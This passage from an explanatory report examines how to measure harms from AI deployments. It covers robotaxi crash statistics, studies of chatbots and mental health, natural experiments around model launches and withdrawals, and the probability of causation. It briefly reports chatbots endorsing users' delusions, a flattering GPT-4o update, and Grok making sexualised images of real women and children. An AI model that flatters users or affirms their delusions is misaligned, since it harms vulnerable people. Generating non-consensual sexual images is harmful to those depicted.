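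Every vehicle in this study had crashed, whereas an ordinary case-control study would include vehicles that hadn't. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes in daylight and 50 at dawn or dusk, while automated cars that drive as many miles as the human drivers in each condition have 200 and 40. The odds ratio for dawn and dusk is (40/200)/(50/1,000), or 4, even though the automated cars are safer in both conditions, because their advantage is smaller at dawn and dusk. The study's odds ratio of 5.25 can direct engineers to a weakness, but it doesn't show that automated cars are five times as dangerous as human-driven cars at dawn or dusk.

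Companies' towing practices can also distort the mix of crash types. Robotaxi operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after slight damage. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as severe, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

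The narratives also reflect the perspective of the companies that write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the narratives. Teoh and colleagues also relied on narratives to decide which vehicle struck the other, so their figure of two Waymo cars rear-ending others may be too low.

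### Who decides when the system drives

The operator of a driverless fleet decides where and when its cars work, and researchers can often find a human benchmark for the same area. With a Level 2 system, each driver decides when to switch it on, perhaps many times in a trip. Drivers may prefer to use it on quiet motorways and take over in busy streets or heavy rain.

Suppose motorways have one crash per million miles and city streets have four, with or without driver assistance. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, assisted driving has 1.3 crashes per million miles and manual driving has 3.1. The relative risk is 0.42, even though the system has no effect on safety. An analyst with detailed trip logs could adjust for road type and weather, and causal machine learning would suit the task. But drivers may also take over because they have just noticed a danger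 that the logs may not record.

The effect of a Level 2 system also depends on how drivers behave while using it. IIHS says that the monotony of supervising the car can wear down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A study of the software alone would miss crashes that happen because the driver stopped watching the road.

The crash reports are also weaker for these systems. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and NHTSA says that a manufacturer without good telemetry may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer that equips its cars to detect every crash may therefore appear more dangerous than one that relies on customers to report them. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, criticised the 2025 order for doing little about companies' underreporting.

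## What have studies of users shown about chatbots and mental health?

No public source tracks chatbot use and harms the way mileage and crash reports do for robotaxis, so researchers have collected their own data by gathering case reports, surveying the public, following people's Reddit posts and running randomised trials. The case reports describe very serious harms but have no comparison group. The trials have good comparison groups, but they last only a few weeks and tend to exclude the people who seem most at risk.

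### Collections of cases

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. People described harm they had experienced themselves in 95 accounts, and a relative, partner, friend or other acquaintance described it in the other 90. Clinicians who read the accounts found signs of delusions in 102 (55%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide.

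Overall, 32% of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this figure is too low because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about one. Among people who reported their own harm, the share was 55%. The missing question may also have affected the clinicians' judgement of whether an illness was new. They suspected a first episode in 59% of the second-hand accounts and 32% of the first-hand ones. They agreed only weakly on this point (kappa 0.35).

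Even an accurate figure for the share of cases with earlier illness would not show what the chatbot did. In the invented example, the chatbot is harmless, yet vulnerable people are 20% of users and have 71% of users' crises (2,000 out of 2,800). We would expect a high share of earlier illness whether chatbots make vulnerable people worse or those people would have become ill anyway.

ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts, which is within the range that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for its share of chatbot users, so this is not evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous per user than its rivals. Most of the harm in the dated accounts began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update and introduced memory across conversations. But chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened in August, when recent harms were probably fresher in people's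 minds.

In a study published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, researchers at Aarhus University searched the medical notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The notes of 126 patients contained at least one of these terms. In 38 cases, the notes were compatible with a chatbot having harmed the patient's mental health, most often in connection with delusions. The notes of 32 patients described uses that might have helped, such as companionship or learning about symptoms.

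Neither 38 out of 53,974 (0.07%) nor 38 out of 126 (30%) measures how often chatbots caused harm. The first fraction counts every patient without a relevant note as unharmed, but staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and nobody knows how many patients used one. The second depends on which conversations staff chose to write down, and they may be more likely to mention a chatbot that worries them. The 38 may also include patients who would have deteriorated without a chatbot.

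The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributed part of the rise in apparent harms to greater awareness among staff, but thought many more cases had gone undetected. The researchers stressed that they had not shown a direct causal relationship.

The OECD's monitor still recorded the study as an incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions and suicides. An analyst who relied on the entry would mistake 38 uncertain cases for an established effect.

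### Surveys and an emulated trial

Surveys include people who stayed well, so researchers can compare frequent users with others. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression than everyone else. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race, ethnicity and whether people lived in a city, and also adjusting for social media use made no difference.

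The survey had no data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses. About a quarter of the less frequent users also had moderate depression or worse, so the odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2. An earlier illness that quadrupled the risk could produce this result if it were only 1.3 times as common among daily users. The survey also measured AI use and depression at the same time, so depression may have led people to use AI more.

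The same team then tried to imitate a randomised trial. In a target trial emulation, researchers specify the trial they would ideally run, including who could join, what each group would do and when follow-up would start. They then select and weight people from existing data to match that plan as closely as possible. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health*, used three survey waves between June 2024 and January 2025. At the start, 2,862 of 19,099 adults used generative AI at least several times a week.

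At follow-up, these frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than the other participants, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The study also used causal forests and found no significant variation in the effect between people (p = 0.81). In the earlier survey, people who used AI every day scored about 1 point higher than people who never used it. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two results, but the studies defined frequent use differently. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers suggesting that confounding may have produced the earlier association.

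However, only 3,109 people (16%) returned for follow-up. If frequent AI use had raised scores by an average of 1.2 points among those who dropped out, the average effect on all 19,099 people would have been about 1 point, even though the estimate for those who returned was −0.18. Weighting wouldn't fully correct for the dropouts if people who become severely depressed tend to stop answering surveys.

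The study also combined every generative AI product into one exposure. Suppose a tenth of the frequent users used a companion app that raised their scores by 3 points, and no other product had any effect. The average for all frequent users would rise by only 0.3 points, well within the confidence interval. The last survey wave ended in January 2025, three months before the GPT-4o update, so the study couldn't have detected harm from that version.

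It also couldn't have detected a rare, severe harm. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 470 of them remained, and 470 users in the invented example would have about one crisis a year. Such a harm would barely change the average score either. If AI use raised one user in a thousand from mild to severe depression, an increase of 15 points, the average would rise by 0.015 points, a hundredth of the width of the confidence interval. The causal forests used the same few hundred frequent users, so a vulnerable group making up 1% of them would have contained about five people. Perlis and colleagues accept that their result doesn't exclude harm to vulnerable individuals. They also measured depression, whereas the clinicians who read the 185 accounts found delusions far more often than depression.

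### Companion apps and loneliness

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being. They also tended to have fewer close friends and relatives, so a comparison of companion users with non-users would need to adjust for the size of their social networks.

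Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to adjust for such differences using Reddit posts. They found users of the companion app Replika by searching for phrases such as "my Replika", and examined what each person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then used text classifiers to detect language typical of loneliness, depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

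The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who didn't post about AI assistants. They used propensity score matching to compare people who seemed equally likely to be Replika users, judging by their Reddit activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group. The table shows how Replika users differed from each group.

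| Language in posts | Compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 91% more | 106% more | 63% more |
| Suicidal thoughts | 52% more | 28% more | 38% more |
| Depression | 6% more | No significant difference | 15% more |
| Anxiety | No significant difference | 20% less | No significant difference |
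| Interpersonal focus | 10% more | 13% more | 13% more |

Yuan and colleagues treat interpersonal focus as a good sign. They also compared Replika users with other groups in a difference-in-differences analysis, which removes any stable difference between the groups. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts rose more among Replika users than in any of the comparison groups. The results for anxiety were less consistent. In interviews, 18 users of companion apps described emotional support as well as over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

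The consistent rise in loneliness and suicidal language is worrying, but a change in people's lives could have caused both the rise and their interest in Replika. The paper paraphrases a post by someone who has been losing friends and wonders whether Replika could help. Matching on the previous year's posts may miss a recent loss like this, and difference-in-differences can't remove its effect because it isn't stable over time. Economists who study job training call a similar problem "Ashenfelter's dip", after Orley Ashenfelter, who showed in 1978 that trainees' earnings tend to fall just before they enrol.

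The measurements have problems too. A person's first post in a Replika forum may come months after they first use the app. The researchers collected each person's entire Reddit timeline, so the later posts may include discussions of loneliness in the Replika forums. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in tests, which may not be enough for rare kinds of language. If 1% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts, and a classifier correctly sorted 90% of the posts that did and 90% of those that didn't, more than nine in ten of the posts it flagged would be false alarms.

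### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes the confounding, but each trial measures only the differences between the groups it compares. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. The researchers assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

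People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. They chose how much to use it, so this finding is observational and subject to the usual confounding. Every group used the chatbot, so the lack of an effect from the assigned conditions doesn't show that it was harmless.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions that differed in a single trait, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 had only one conversation.

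Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased people's sadness at ending conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The warmer versions were also more engaging, but the difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The trial gives good evidence that a warmer version of a model creates more attachment, but not that it makes people ill.

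In a much smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to discuss their problems with ChatGPT nine times over three weeks, and asked 43 others not to use chatbots for psychological help. Another 44 used a therapy app. On one scale, the ChatGPT group's depression scores fell by 0.44 standard deviations relative to the group asked not to use chatbots. But a second depression scale showed no significant difference, and neither did measures of anxiety and well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers, and the trial excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment.

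In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also met more people in person. Emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some of those who gave it up said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead.

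Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less reliable because 24% of the 14-day group and 34% of the one-day group had dropped out by then. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out some of the people most attached to their chatbots.

These results can be consistent with experiments in which chatbots relieve loneliness, because the comparison groups were different. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 paper, describes evidence that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. In another study it cites, daily texting with a companion chatbot helped less than texting with another person. A chatbot could therefore ease loneliness if it replaces watching videos but increase it if it replaces calling a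 friend.

### Average effects and severe cases

None of these studies isolates the effect of one version of a commercial chatbot on mental illness. Kuta and colleagues came closest, but they told participants what to talk about, and ChatGPT's free tier switched from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when users reached their message limit. Kirk and colleagues isolated the effect of a change to a model, but they used versions made for research. The Reddit study covered one brand over more than two years without separating its versions, and Zhao and colleagues blocked more than 30 assistants at once.

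Chatbots can severely harm some users even if their average effect is near zero. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 of them (180,000 people) would have a first psychotic episode in a year without the chatbot, and that the chatbot causes an episode in another 1 in 100,000 (9,000 people). The relative risk would be 1.05. A year-long randomised trial would need about 64 million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. Among the 625 people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the expected number of extra episodes over a year would be 0.006.

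Case reports can't establish such an effect either, because some of the 180,000 users who would fall ill anyway would discuss their delusions with the chatbot. Some cases, including deaths that have led to lawsuits, may still provide strong evidence about what happened to one person.

The trials may also be too short to detect harms that take longer to develop. Participants in the longest trial used a chatbot for four weeks. Of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 64 gave the length of chatbot use, and the median was 12 months.

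## Can the date of a launch or withdrawal reveal its effect?

People choose whether to use a chatbot, but not when a company releases or withdraws it. If a deployment reaches some people before others for reasons unrelated to their risk of harm, the difference in timing creates a natural experiment. An analyst can then compare changes in harm instead of levels, which removes the effect of any confounder that stays constant, even an unmeasured one.

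### Comparing changes instead of levels

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group. The table applies it to the invented example, in which the chatbot is harmless and crises rise 10% nationwide.

| | Year before launch | Year after launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,800 | 3,080 | +280 |
| Non-users | 1,450 | 1,595 | +145 |
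| Difference | 1,350 | 1,485 | +135 |

The true number of extra crises is zero. Difference-in-differences gives 135, which is much closer than the 1,485 from comparing the two groups after the launch or the 280 from comparing users before and after it.

The method relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the deployment. This assumption fails here because a 10% rise adds more crises to the group that started with more. The trends are parallel in proportional terms, since crises rose by 10% in both groups, so a comparison of ratios correctly finds no effect. Data from earlier years can help an analyst choose between comparing differences and comparing ratios, but they can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel after the launch.

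The parallel trends assumption also fails if people start using a chatbot because something in their lives has just changed, as may have happened with the Replika users on Reddit. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole populations that gained access at different times, regardless of which members chose to use the chatbot.

Facebook's early expansion allowed such a comparison. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, then admitted one college after another until it opened to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched its arrival dates at 775 American colleges with a health survey that collected more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008. They reconstructed most of the dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page. The survey asked students about symptoms such as hopelessness and exhaustion whether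 or not they used Facebook, so the results didn't depend on anyone blaming the site.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was largest among students whose age, gender and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk.

Facebook started with selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health than students at colleges that got it later. Difference-in-differences removes that gap if it was stable over time, and the result also held in a model that gave each group of colleges its own straight-line trend.

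The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate is the average effect on all students at a college. That mattered little because, at the first 100 colleges, there were 86 users for every 100 undergraduates by September 2005. If only 5% of students had joined, and Facebook affected only its users, the same harm to each user would have changed the college average by just 0.005 standard deviations. Low adoption would make many AI products hard to study this way. The estimate also applies to an early version of the site. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that this version had no feed of content and no general photo sharing.

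### When a product arrives at different times

When launches are staggered, a standard regression partly compares new adopters with earlier ones, which can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose a chatbot causes 1 extra crisis per 1,000 students in its first year at a college and 3 in its second. College A gets it in 2024 and college B in 2025, and nothing else changes. From 2024 to 2025, the crisis rate rises by 1 per 1,000 at B and by 2 at A. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B would conclude that the chatbot prevents 1 crisis per 1,000.

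Newer estimators avoid this problem by comparing each adopter only with places that haven't adopted yet. The Facebook study was at risk of this problem because the effect grew the longer students had access, but several of the newer estimators supported its original result.

Machine learning helps when trends are parallel only among similar places. For example, mental health may have been changing differently at large universities than at small colleges. Double machine learning (DML) can adjust for college characteristics that affect both early access and the change in mental health, but not for another event that coincides with the launch.

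*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used difference-in-differences to study an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got the tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. Across 279,131 petitions, the tool changed how people wrote but did not make their petitions more successful. However, Australia was the only comparison country, so a local event during those 11 weeks, such as an election, could have distorted the result.

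### Building a comparison group

Sometimes no single place makes a good comparison. The synthetic control method instead uses a weighted average of several unaffected places, with weights chosen so that the average matches the affected place before the change. For instance, if a city's crisis rate has always been midway between the rates of two other cities, their average can be used to estimate what the city's rate would have been without the deployment.

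With many candidate places and only a few months of data, an analyst can find weights that reproduce the past perfectly but forecast badly because they fit random noise. Machine learning methods limit this by penalising complicated combinations and testing forecasts on earlier months not used to choose the weights.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used synthetic controls to study what happened after the deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The study tracked three other sites for 48 weeks and forecast deepfake activity on each site from other kinds of pornography there.

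Activity rose above the forecast on all three sites. An analyst who looked only at MrDeepfakes would have seen deepfake sharing fall to zero, when some of it had probably moved elsewhere. The study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the vote, and on one site posting had begun to rise before either event. The forecasts could also be too high or too low if people who arrived from MrDeepfakes posted other pornography.

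### When the timing is a choice

German petrol stations decide when to start using pricing software. A station with an ambitious new manager might adopt the software and also raise its prices for other reasons, so even comparing price changes at stations that adopted it with those at stations that didn't could give a misleading estimate of the software's effect.

An instrumental variable, which changes exposure but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, can solve this problem. In the simplest case

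effect = difference in outcome/difference in exposure

where both differences are between people or firms with and without the instrument. Suppose 50% of stations adopt the software if their brand's head office supports it and 10% adopt it otherwise. If margins are 0.4 cents per litre higher at stations with this support, the effect of adoption is 0.4/0.4, or 1 cent per litre. This figure applies to the stations that adopted because of the support, which may not be typical.

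Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this approach. German law requires stations to report price changes to a public agency in real time, so the researchers could measure the harm, higher margins, at every station. They had no list of stations that used the software and had to infer it from their behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the procedure in a summary with the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in four things:

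- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors
- how it responded to crude oil prices
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017, when suppliers were making the software widely available. The instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, a proxy for head office support.

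| Stations or market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| Average adopting station | About +15% |
| Station with no local competitor | No increase |
| Market of two or three stations, only some adopting | No increase |
| Market of two or three stations, all adopting | Almost +40% |

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Where every station had adopted it, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, so cutting prices won few extra customers.

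An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues, from 2021, shows how much an estimate can depend on the way exposure is inferred. It used three markers instead of four, classified 30% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9% on average. For two-station markets in which both stations adopted, it estimated a rise of 38%, close to the later figure. Margins in those markets began to rise only about a year after adoption, so a study that stopped after six months would have missed the increase.

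The instrument would fail if head offices that supported the software also changed their pricing policy in other ways. As a check, the draft used local broadband quality as an instrument and found similar, somewhat larger effects. DML can strengthen such a study by predicting the instrument, exposure and outcome from measured confounders. This would help if, for example, supportive brands had more stations in wealthy towns. But no algorithm can determine from the data alone whether an instrument affects the outcome other than through the exposure.

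The researchers didn't know which company's software each station used, so they could estimate the effect of a type of AI system but not of a particular deployment.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Users did not choose the date of the withdrawal or the restoration, which makes the withdrawal an unusually clean natural experiment.

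*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used it to test whether Fable 5 helped programmers. The study followed 297 developers who had used the model in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that developers merged into their projects within seven days.

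Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Fable 5's share of the group's code changes was about 54 points higher when the model was available than during the suspension. Treating availability as an instrument gives 1.4/0.54, or roughly 2.6 points for each change that used the model. Hua's own estimate is 2.7 points.

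A placebo test compared two periods without Fable 5, before its release and during the suspension, and found a difference of −2.6 points. Chance could explain this difference, but it is larger than the main estimate. Developers were already merging 93% of their changes before the release, which left little room for improvement. Most of the affected developers switched to Opus 4.8, so the study compares one model with another rather than with no AI.

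The suspension also disrupted the measurement of exposure. Hua identified the model from the descriptions of code changes, and fewer descriptions named a model during the suspension. An analysis of all the developers' changes, including those that named no model, gave an effect of 0.5 points.

The outcome closest to a harm was the share of changes that developers later reversed. Access to Fable 5 had no measurable effect on that share, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.4 percentage points.

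### Companions that disappear

GPT-4o has no single withdrawal date, so an analyst would be wrong to assume that all use stopped at once. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after complaints. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available through its programming interface for the time being.

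*Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied the August change in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. It used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend past an event and measures any jump or change in slope. The mood of the posts had been improving but began to decline after the release of GPT-5. Members were also sharing fewer creative images and discussing software updates more, so the decline may partly reflect a change in topics rather than in how members felt.

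*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes to AI companions, including GPT-4o's removal, and analyses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 such changes. It uses forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Language suggesting anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Suicidal language rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model.

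The researchers' choice of events makes an average rise in distress more likely, because they included a change only if it had completely cut off users' access to a companion or had already provoked a documented negative reaction. Forum data also can't show whether members became more distressed or distressed members posted more. The pooled results don't isolate the effect of any one withdrawal.

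Even solid evidence that withdrawing the companion caused distress wouldn't show that it had been good for people. Heavy drinkers can become ill when they stop suddenly, even though alcohol was harming them. So an analyst can't estimate the harm from a launch by reversing the sign of a withdrawal's effect.

Incident databases make launch and withdrawal dates still harder to use, because an entry can be dated later than the harm it describes. For example, the OECD's monitor has an entry dated 13 February 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), about eight lawsuits over harms alleged to have happened earlier. A monthly count would show this as a new incident in the month the model was retired.

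### Grok's image editing

In Grok's case, exposure jumped because of publicity. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Large numbers of users then went to the chatbot's account on X, many of them to undress women and children in photographs. According to an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Grok produced more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from that day to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

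On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later, the company announced that it had blocked all X users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

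AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of a sample of 20,000 images from around New Year, but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. The measures on X probably contributed, though the fall came too early for the second announcement to explain most of it. Interest in the craze may also have been fading, and there was no comparison group to show by how much.

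The number of images can also stay large while the share falls. If users had kept generating images at the rate of early January, 10% of nine days' output would have been 440,000 images, more than Grok's entire output in the nine days before the surge. Grok's own website and app remained open and could produce more explicit images than its X account, so some users may have moved there. On 21 January, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that users were still generating sexually explicit images.

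### A design for Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI offers a better opportunity to study harm to users, because it withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s but kept it for adults. The company announced the change in October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It first limited minors to two hours a day, then ended their access on 25 November. The withdrawal could reduce harm or increase it. Some users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) supported protecting minors but described the app as a source of comfort that teenagers would lose.

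A suitable outcome would be hospital treatment for self-harm or a psychiatric crisis, from health records that cover every case.

Researchers could compare 16-year-olds with 19-year-olds, using dates of birth from the health records. Ages from the app would be unreliable because young people can easily sign up with a false age, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes.

The study could cover the three months before the October announcement and the three months after 25 November, leaving out the weeks between, when users had limited access and could prepare. Researchers should examine the first two weeks after the ban separately, since distress at losing a companion might come before any benefit. School terms and holidays affect the two age groups differently, so researchers should also subtract the previous year's corresponding difference.

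Several things could still bias or blur the result:

- Teenagers may switch to another chatbot or pretend to be adults. The study would then measure the effect of restricting one app while others remained available, so researchers would also need data on how much chatbot use actually fell.
- Publicity about the ban may prompt parents to take a child to hospital sooner, which would raise the number of recorded cases. Injuries that need treatment in any case would be less sensitive to this than visits for distress.
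- Other companies, including Meta, have restricted minors' use of AI companions. A restriction in the same months could produce part of the effect.

The biggest difficulty is that most teenagers don't use the app. Suppose 5% of each age group use it, the app raises users' annual risk of a crisis from 2 to 3 per 1,000, and half of the 16-year-old users keep using it after the ban. The crisis rate among all 16-year-olds would fall only from 2.05 to 2.025 per 1,000. The study would need about 400 million people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

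If Character.AI let researchers link its accounts to hospital records, they could study only its users. The rate among 16-year-old users would fall from 3 to 2.5 per 1,000, and about 1.3 million users in each age group would be enough. Subtracting the previous year's difference would roughly double both numbers. The app has more than 20 million monthly users of all ages worldwide, so even the smaller study would probably need hospital records from several countries.

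## Can an average effect show that a deployment caused one person's harm?

A study of Character.AI's age limit could estimate how many crises the app causes among teenagers, but a parent who sues the company over a child's death needs to know whether the app caused that death. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, distinguish between working out the effects of a cause, such as what happens to people who use a chatbot, and working out the cause of an effect that a particular person has already suffered.

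American courts make a similar distinction. In 2014, more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to prove general causation, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it had caused theirs. The court decided that they had not proved general causation for the three lower doses. It was willing to consider general causation for the highest dose, 80 mg, but found no proof of specific causation in the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

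### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a person who used a deployment and came to harm would have escaped the harm without it:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0, given that the person was exposed and harmed)

An AIID editor who applies the but-for test can only guess at this probability, but data on groups can limit its possible values.

Suppose 2 in 1,000 users would have a crisis without a chatbot and 3 in 1,000 have one with it, a relative risk (RR) of 1.5. If the chatbot protects nobody, two of the three would have had a crisis anyway, and PN is one in three. The general formula is

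PN = (RR − 1)/RR

which gives 33% for a relative risk of 1.5, 50% for 2 and 67% for 3.

Now suppose the chatbot also prevents one of the two original crises. Three users still have a crisis, so the chatbot must have caused two of them, and PN is 67%. If it prevents both, it caused all three. The relative risk is 1.5 in every case, so it can't tell us which is true. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the limits that apply when there is no confounding:

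max[0, (RR − 1)/RR] ≤ PN ≤ min[1, (1 − r₀)/r₁]

Here r₁ is the risk with the deployment and r₀ is the risk without it. For rare harms the upper limit is 1, so a relative risk of 1.5 is consistent with any PN from 33% to 100%. The simple formula is exact only if there is no confounding and the deployment protects nobody. If it protects some people, the formula gives the lowest possible value of PN.

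### When the relative risk is confounded

In the invented example, the relative risk of 1.93 gives a PN of 48%. The true PN is zero, because the chatbot has never caused a crisis.

Tian and Pearl also give a lower limit that allows for confounding. In terms of the example, it is

PN ≥ (crises that occurred − crises if nobody had used the chatbot)/crises among users

where the first two numbers cover users and non-users together. There were 4,250 crises, and there would have been 4,250 without the chatbot, so the lower limit is 0/2,800, or zero. If the chatbot protects nobody, zero is also the exact answer. Otherwise PN could be as high as 100%, because a chatbot with no average effect might cause as many crises as it prevents.

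To use this limit, an analyst has to know how many crises would have happened if nobody had used the chatbot. A randomised experiment could provide that number, and so could double machine learning if the data include every important confounder.

Confounding can also hide causation, as Tian and Pearl show with invented data about a painkiller. In a randomised experiment, 16 in 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 in 1,000 of the others. The simple formula gives a PN of 12.5%. Outside the experiment, 2 of the 1,000 people who choose the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it. At the experiment's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The people who avoided it account for all 28, so neither of the two users who died would have died without it, and PN is 100%. Real data will rarely be this neat, but the example shows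 that combining an experiment with ordinary usage records can reveal more than either does alone.

An analyst can make the estimate more specific to an individual by using rates for similar people. In the earlier variant of the example, where the chatbot doubles the risk only for vulnerable people, users have 4,800 crises, 2,000 more than they would have without it. If the chatbot protects nobody from a crisis, PN is 42% across all users who had one. It is 50% for the 4,000 who were vulnerable and zero for the other 800.

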